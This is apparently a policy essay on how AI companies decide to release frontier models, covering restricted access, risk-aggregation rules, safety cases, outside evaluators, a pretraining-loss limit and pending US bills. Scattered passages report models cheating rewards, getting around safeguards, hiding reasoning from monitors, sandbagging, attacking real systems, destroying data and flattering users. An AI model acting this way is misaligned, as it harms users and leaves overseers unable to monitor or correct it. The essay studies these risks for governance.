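A company could limit this downside by blocking such research, as Anthropic tried to do with Fable 5, but that also removes some of the benefit. In comments under *Model access for third-parties*, safety researchers complained that Fable 5's safeguards blocked their work. One commenter wrote that Apollo Research lacked a version without the strict limits on AI research. A public release can therefore leave a large gap between insiders and the outside researchers it should help.

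The author tentatively thinks Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, because the model posed no significant risk of a global catastrophe. That is a very high threshold for delaying a release. A wave of attacks on hospitals would not be a global catastrophe, but preventing one could easily justify a two-month delay. In April, Anthropic also lacked the safeguards it later put around Fable 5. The argument about internal use is stronger than the argument for releasing Mythos early.

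### Who chooses the users

Restricted access requires someone to decide who gets the model, and it gives the first users an advantage over everyone else. Anthropic chose the first partners for Mythos Preview, and the government approved the first customers for GPT-5.6.

Stimson worries that such decisions will concentrate power in a few companies and government agencies. The government had recently clashed with Anthropic over the military's use of Claude, so its controls on Fable 5 raised the suspicion that it could use safety rules to punish companies that disagree with it. Other countries also learned from the order that the United States could cut off their access at any time, which gives them a reason to choose Chinese models.

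Some supporters of the administration also had doubts. Axios reported that David Sacks, who had defended the order against Fable 5, warned two weeks later that restricting access to the best American models could weaken the country's position in the AI race. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, wanted clear rules and complained of "a moving target".

However, general release does not give everyone equal power. Selected partners still got Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions than the Fable 5 model released to the public, and Anthropic controlled both. Giving everyone the unrestricted version would spread power more widely, but criminals would get that version too.

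Outsiders could also learn more without a wide release. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026) calls for independent audits, published data on how models perform, and funding so that academic and civil-society researchers can use them. *Model access for third-parties* recommends giving outside safety groups models as good as those insiders use. Giving access to just three to five of the most important groups might provide most of the benefit. AI Futures considers limited access a poor substitute for public release because it does less to show what models can do and to make the public aware of it. Still, a few well-informed outsiders could help a great deal if the main worry is that a company will miss a dangerous flaw in its own model, though they would do much less about the advantage that early access gives large companies.

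### Reasons to wait anyway

Releasing a model is harder to reverse than it looks, even when the model runs on the developer's own servers. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o, users protested. Businesses also build products on a model and lose money if it disappears, and any copies that competitors have trained on its answers remain after the developer shuts it down. By contrast, a company that has waited too long can usually release the model the next day, although it can't recover the lost time.

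Delay can also give defenders time, and Anthropic's partners used it to find thousands of serious software flaws, by the company's count. Stimson, which generally opposes restrictions, concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. It also points out that flaws still have to be repaired once they are found, and that software makers already struggle to keep up with reports. The value of the delay therefore depends largely on how many flaws are repaired before similar models spread.

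In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei applies a similar test to AI development. Amodei writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behavior. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if they used it to improve alignment.

Being unable to fix everything is a poor excuse for leaving a serious fault that the company knows how to fix. Nobody knows how to stop a model from ever making up facts, so a company that waited for that would wait indefinitely. But when Anthropic released Fable 5, it had already developed better safeguards against hidden instructions on web pages and had not finished deploying them. It could have held back web browsing until those safeguards were ready and still released the rest of the model. Customers who needed browsing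 could have kept using Opus 4.8, which was much harder to attack this way.

### The debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI

By November 2026, some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were asking whether the strongest models should ever reach the public. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the discussions. They said that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models were difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release them safely.

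The sources were worried about how the companies train and monitor these models. A model trained with rewards can learn to cheat, including by getting around safeguards. The most advanced models had also shown signs of hiding their reasoning or giving a false account of it to satisfy monitors. Some insiders thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profit first.

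Another proposal was for companies to keep future frontier models internal. They could then sell products for business, science or mathematics that draw on the models, so customers would benefit without using them directly. The public already learns about some abilities through companies' internal use of models. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years.

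OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson responded to the proposal more directly: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic said its responsibility begins in training and includes how it uses its own models, and that it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage.

Some of the models that broke into real systems over the summer were unreleased, which supports Anthropic's point. The employees mainly worried that they could not control the models, and a company that uses such a model for its own research faces that danger every day.

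Six days after the article, Amodei announced changes to how Anthropic releases its models and uses them internally. Constantin reports that the company paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers against misuse. It also postponed the first stage of training for its next generation of models from November to January, to improve their alignment and protect them from theft. After training any model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research to improve later models.

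These measures only partly address the AI Futures objection. Postponing the training slows development, as the note recommended. But the pause on public release has no end date, while the new limit on internal research lasts two weeks. If the classifiers take three months, Anthropic's researchers could spend ten or eleven weeks using a model to improve its successors before its public release. Amodei called the 14-day wait an experiment and said it might get longer.

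The AI Futures Project goes further in a later proposal, *How to pace the US frontier*, where the first option is a mandatory temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a full halt, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely. But he wants a law requiring companies to assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or use one internally. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had objected in September to letting the industry regulate itself, and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow.

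Withholding a model is not automatically the safe choice, although that does not justify releasing one with serious faults. The four premises concern only what happens if the company releases the model. If one of them is false, the company still has to consider what it will do with the model instead, and in 2026 companies usually continued to use it.

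## Rules for deciding when several risks are present

A company that has established the first three premises still needs the fourth, that risks it can accept one by one are also acceptable together. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that developers decide separately whether to accept each risk, and often leave out any assessment across domains or make it only implicitly.

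### How small risks add up

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing a serious failure in each of four domains over a year, and the failures are independent. The chance of avoiding all four is 0.98⁴, or about 92.2%, which leaves a 7.8% chance of at least one. A company that would accept a 2% chance of serious failure but not 5% could approve each domain separately and still have a release it should reject. To keep the overall chance at 2%, it would have to reduce the chance in each domain to about 0.5%.

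Real failures often share a cause. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights would get past both the hacking and biology safeguards. If the four failures in the example always happened together, the chance of at least one in a given year would be only 2%, but the chance of all four would also be 2%, compared with about one in six million if they were independent. Failures that coincide can also make each other worse, since a hospital in the middle of an epidemic is less able to handle a cyberattack.

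One problem can also make several risk estimates wrong at once. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to do badly on purpose on questions about dangerous knowledge, a monitor reading its reasoning missed most of the deliberate mistakes. If a model did this without being told, the company might underrate several risks.

Published ratings are little help in checking whether the total risk is within a limit. For example, Anthropic rated Fable 5's risk from misalignment as very low and its risk from novel weapons as low, but these ratings can't be added together. Rough numerical ranges would be more useful, even if wide.

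### One release under four rules

In a hypothetical example, a company delayed a model because of its hacking ability and has since built safeguards. Measuring all harms in a common unit, it estimates that a year of general release would cause 4 units of harm from cyberattacks, 4 from biological weapons, 7 from the model's own conduct and 7 from harm to users, for a total of 22. Its limits are 8 in any domain and 20 in total. The model it would replace causes 18 units of harm a year, and the new one would bring 30 units of benefit.

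In the formulas below, h is the expected harm in one domain, H is the total and B is the benefit. L, T and M are limits that the company chooses.

| Rule | Formula | In the example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A limit for every domain | h₁ ≤ L₁, h₂ ≤ L₂, and so on | 4, 4, 7 and 7 are all below 8 | Release |
| A limit on total expected harm | h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + h₄ ≤ T | 22 is above 20 | Do not release |
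| A limit on marginal risk | H(new) − H(old) ≤ M | 22 − 18 = 4 | Release if M is at least 4 |
| Net benefit compared with the best alternative | B − H ≥ the net benefit of every alternative | 30 − 22 = 8 | Release if no alternative scores above 8 |

The rules give different answers for the same model and the same estimates, so a company that hasn't chosen a rule in advance can pick whichever one allows the release it wants.

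### Limits for each domain

Domain limits are the easiest to use. Biologists can set one for biological weapons and clinicians another for self-harm without agreeing on a common unit of risk. Separate limits also keep a large danger in one domain from being obscured by small ones elsewhere.

Four limits of 8 allow a total of 32 units of harm, far more than the company would accept. Adding domains raises that total. If the company split user harm into mental health and bad advice, with a limit of 8 for each, it could approve up to 40 units, even though the split would make no one safer.

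The rule also doesn't cover domains that have no limit. A model that did very large harm to distressed users would still pass the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

### A limit on the total

A total limit stops harms in different domains from adding up to too much, but by itself it would allow the release of a model that causes 20 units of harm, all through cyberattacks. It works better alongside a limit for each domain.

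It also requires someone to decide how many deleted databases are as bad as one suicide. Ziosi and colleagues note that harms are hard to compare partly because they differ in kind, and no formula solves that problem. The choice of weights can decide the result. If the company in the example gave user harm 70% of its current weight, the total would fall from 22 to 19.9 and the model would pass. The company should therefore publish its weights and show whether other reasonable weights would change the decision.

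Expected harm also doesn't distinguish routine damage from rare disasters. The 4 units from biology could mean 4 units every year, or a one-in-a-thousand chance of 4,000. The second is worse in at least one way, because a developer can learn from small failures and correct them but may get no chance to correct a catastrophe. A company can therefore set a separate limit on the chance of catastrophe. Aviation regulators similarly expect any system failure that would destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, however useful the aircraft is.

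Aircraft engineers can estimate such numbers because they have long records of how parts fail. AI companies have much less evidence. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which draws on the practice of other industries, found that AI companies did not seem to set limits on risk and instead defined their limits by a model's capabilities. Capabilities are easier to test than risk, but they don't show how much harm a model will cause with a particular set of safeguards. The paper discusses using risk limits both directly and indirectly in decisions. A company could use them indirectly by setting a capability threshold at the point where it thinks the risk would become too high.

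### A limit on marginal risk

Marginal risk is useful because a new model usually replaces an older one. If the old model is withdrawn, the 4 units of risk that the release adds are a better guide to its effect than the new model's total of 22. If the company keeps both models on sale and the new one attracts new users, the release could add almost 22. OpenAI, for example, kept GPT-4o available for months after GPT-5 replaced it.

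The larger problem is that each release can raise the baseline. Suppose the company lets each model add up to 5 units of harm, and five models in a row add 4 each. Harm goes from 18 to 38, yet every release passes. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and concludes that companies or regulators must first set a stable level of tolerable risk.

Rivals can also raise the baseline. If a competitor released a model that caused 21 units of harm, the company could compare its own model with the competitor's and find that it adds only 1 unit, although it is as dangerous as before. The competitor could then use the company's release to justify its own next release. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline "could easily lead to an exponential growth in risk".

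Marginal risk is safer as a way to decide how closely to examine a model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which covers downloadable models, recommends the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring for releases that exceed the best closed models. Releases that match those models would get standardized tests, and much weaker ones would get lighter checks. The framework also notes that comparing models on release day does not show how much harm people will later do with a model.

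### Benefits, harms and the alternatives

In the example, benefits of 30 exceed harms of 22, but this shows only that the release is better than having no model. To compare it with the company's other choices, suppose that the old model brings benefits worth 25 a year, and that three months of work would reduce the harm from the new model's conduct from 7 to 4 a year.

| Option for the next year | Benefits | Harms | Net benefit |
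|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old model | 25 | 18 | 7 |
| Release now, without further repair | 30 | 22 | 8 |
| Wait three months, repair the model and release it | 28.75 | 18.75 | 10 |
| Release now and finish the repair after three months | 30 | 19.75 | 10.25 |

Waiting is better than releasing a model that the company will never repair. Releasing now and repairing later scores slightly higher than waiting, because users get the better model sooner. But launches keep engineers busy, which could delay the repair. If the repair took six months after launch, releasing first would score 9.5, and waiting would be the best choice. So the case for delay depends partly on whether the company will do the work once it has paying customers, and on whether anyone can undo the harm done in the meantime.

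This is the only one of the four rules that counts what is lost through delay, but it is also the easiest to abuse. The company that estimates the benefits also earns money from them, while the people harmed may never have used the model. The rule also sets no limit on harm, so benefits of 300 would justify harms of 250.

The result is also sensitive to errors in the estimates. If every harm were 25% higher than the company thought, total harm would be 27.5, the net benefit would fall to 2.5, and both conduct and user harm would exceed their limits. If a decision is justified only when the estimates are exactly right, the company should wait for better estimates before making it.

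### Using the rules together

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, combines an upper limit on risk with a comparison of costs and benefits. It normally treats a risk above the limit as unacceptable whatever the benefits. Below the limit, an employer must keep reducing the risk until further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. For members of the public, the regulator has suggested an upper limit of about a 1-in-10,000 chance of death per year.

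An AI company could do the same by ruling out any option that breaks a domain limit, the total limit or the limit on catastrophe, and then choosing the best remaining option. In the example, it could not release the model today. After the repair, the model would cause 19 units of harm a year, which is within the total limit and only 1 more than the old model causes.

A fixed limit on total harm can sometimes increase harm. Suppose the old model caused 25 units of harm a year and a replacement caused 21. A total limit of 20 would block the replacement and leave people with the more harmful model. The company should then apply the limit to the old model too, or make an exception for a new model that is at least as safe in every domain and takes the old model's place.

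### Safety cases

A safety case puts this reasoning in writing, and Google already requires one for models that cross its higher thresholds. *After Mythos*, a policy article from the US advocacy group ARI, describes a safety case as containing a claim about safety in a particular use, the evidence for that claim, and the remaining assumptions and uncertainties. Energy and aviation companies have long had to make such a case before putting a system into use.

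For Fable 5's reckless actions, the claim might be that the model will rarely destroy a customer's data without permission. The evidence would include Anthropic's replays of real programming sessions. One assumption would be that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere, which is doubtful because its underlying model could often tell when it was being tested. A system card can contain all these facts without showing how much the conclusion depends on that assumption.

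To support premise 4, a safety case would also need a claim about total risk. The developer would have to list causes that could defeat several safeguards at once, such as theft of the model's weights, and explain why the combined risk is still acceptable.

A developer that writes its own safety case can still choose favorable evidence or interpret its rules generously. ARI mentions an allegation that OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for hacking, then deployed it without some of the safeguards critics argued this rating required. ARI therefore wants independent reviewers to assess dangerous models before release. It also points out that a safety case can constrain only the developer's decisions and does not stop abilities from spreading through published research.

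### What to settle before a release

Each domain needs an owner, a person who answers for that risk and can object to the release. It also needs a limit, written down before the company sees the test results. The limit can be a judgment rather than a number of expected harms. For self-harm, the company might require that clinicians comparing transcripts find the new model no worse than the one already on sale. OpenAI had no such limit for sycophancy when it released the flattering GPT-4o update. Someone should also be responsible for the total risk, because the owner of one domain may not notice that all the others are close to their limits.

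The company should then reassess every domain for the number and kinds of people who will get the model, including those who will use it through other companies' products. More users will run into more failures, and a trial with security engineers provides little evidence about how the model will work with teenagers. A later expansion, such as permission to use the model in apps for children, needs another assessment.

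Next, the company should publish a list of unresolved problems. Each entry would give the problem, how often it occurred in tests, who is exposed to it and why the company accepts it. For Fable 5, one entry would have been its weakness against hidden instructions on web pages. Anthropic would have had to explain in that entry why it was not waiting for the better safeguards it had already developed. It may have had a good reason, and readers could have judged it. The company would have to keep some details private, such as the wording of a jailbreak that still works, but it could show them to outside reviewers.

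The company should also decide before launch what would make it withdraw the model, because customers and revenue make withdrawal harder afterward. A useful condition specifies a measurement, a level and a person who must act. For example, the company might promise to restore the previous model within a day if clinicians confirm five cases in one month in which the new one encouraged self-harm. It must also keep a safer model ready to take over. These measures don't work once people have downloaded a model, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* notes, so downloadable models need stricter limits at the start.

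### Evaluators inside the company

The last criterion is outside review, and reviewers need more than a few days with a nearly finished model. Crespo, in *Claude Mythos*, compares Anthropic's restricted release with aviation and nuclear power, where companies must show that a system is safe before they deploy it widely. But no outside body had to approve Anthropic's decision in April, as a regulator must for a new aircraft. Crespo therefore wants independent validation to be mandatory.

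AI companies have begun to let independent evaluators work inside them. The LessWrong post *anthropic has some alignment problems* described Anthropic's plan to have METR review the incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators*, from October 2026, that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the evaluators to delay publication.

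Embedded evaluators could check what outside tests can't reveal, such as whether a company changed a limit after seeing the results or whether its staff had found a problem missing from the published list. But they still need the company's consent, and redactions can remove what readers most want to know. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Nathan Calvin, who had no inside information but suspected that the unredacted version of a METR report on Anthropic contained important measurements of the company's progress.

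Such reviews may soon become more common. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. These auditors may be reluctant to risk losing their contracts, so it matters who can dismiss them and who sees their findings.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit one measure

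In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how capable their models may become, and pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. This approach is simpler than adding up different harms.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed a way to measure progress. Perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. (Models actually predict tokens, which are words or parts of words.) Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called pretraining loss. They measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text.

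OpenAI published the scores of 13 of its models on a sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, adopted the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and argued that companies must share the same rules because careful ones would otherwise fall behind. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that their post did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

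The proposal has a clear advantage over a rule about release because it could stop a company from training a dangerous model, and would therefore also cover models the company keeps for itself. Because greater ability can increase several risks together, a single limit might reduce them all.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw several problems with using it as a limit. Loss doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards good answers and successful actions. Companies could manipulate their loss figures. A limit on pretraining would also push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Lorica (2026),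 summarizing Kaplan's reply in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that companies could keep looking for better training methods while they waited at the limit.

OpenAI's history supports the objection about reinforcement learning. Lorica notes that GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on overall capability and o3 scored 149. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 might therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025.

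Manipulation is also a problem, though auditors could catch the crude forms. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give any word containing that letter a probability of zero. An auditor would notice this at once, but would find it harder to decide whether a company that had switched to a different training method was cheating or doing research.

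Larsen and colleagues work at the AI Futures Project and want AI development to slow down. They think companies could plausibly build a superhuman AI researcher without further improvement in pretraining. They also worry about an overhang, in which unused discoveries build up and could cause a sudden jump once someone breaks or relaxes the limit. They still favor the proposal because an imperfect limit would gain time and companies could improve it later. They also consider a concrete number harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case.

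Kaplan's objections are good reasons not to use perplexity alone, and Pachocki had suggested combining it with other measurements. But perplexity has a more basic weakness for release decisions, because it doesn't show which dangers a model poses. It would not have revealed the change that made GPT-4o flatter its users, since that came from training on their ratings. A large improvement in perplexity would be a sensible reason to repeat every risk assessment, but it can't replace any of them.

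### Who would decide under the US bills

Three bills pending in Congress would take part of the release decision away from companies. Hashim and colleagues report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Who tests the model | What could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary, if the model seems unacceptably dangerous |
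| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Lack of the required approval |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | A government order, but with no binding federal safety standards |

MONITOR requires a model to have approval before release, so doubt about its safety delays it. Under a law that only lets the government block models, a company can release a model despite such doubt unless an official has enough evidence and confidence to act. Licensing therefore suits catastrophic risks better, although a slow regulator could also delay a model that is safer than the one people are using.

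The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three bills with a Republican backer. It would require tests before internal use and before release. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revised FRONTIER Act adds self-improving AI to its list of catastrophic risks, but that the SAFE AI Act is the first bill to address the pace of development directly.

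SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This would help correct the net-benefit rule, because a company that had to pay for a break-in at a stranger's business would count that harm among its own costs. Liability works less well for the largest disasters, which could cost more than any company can pay.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reported that, under the draft, the government would have to show a court that a catastrophe was imminent before it could block a model. Few of the problems in this section could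 meet that test, because the danger often comes from uncertainty or from several moderate risks together.

Whoever decides on a release will still need a rule for combining risks. Under the SAFE AI Act, most of the new powers would take 18 months to start. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but companies would make most release decisions by their own rules until the other powers start. Anthropic released three versions of Fable in the five months from June to November 2026.
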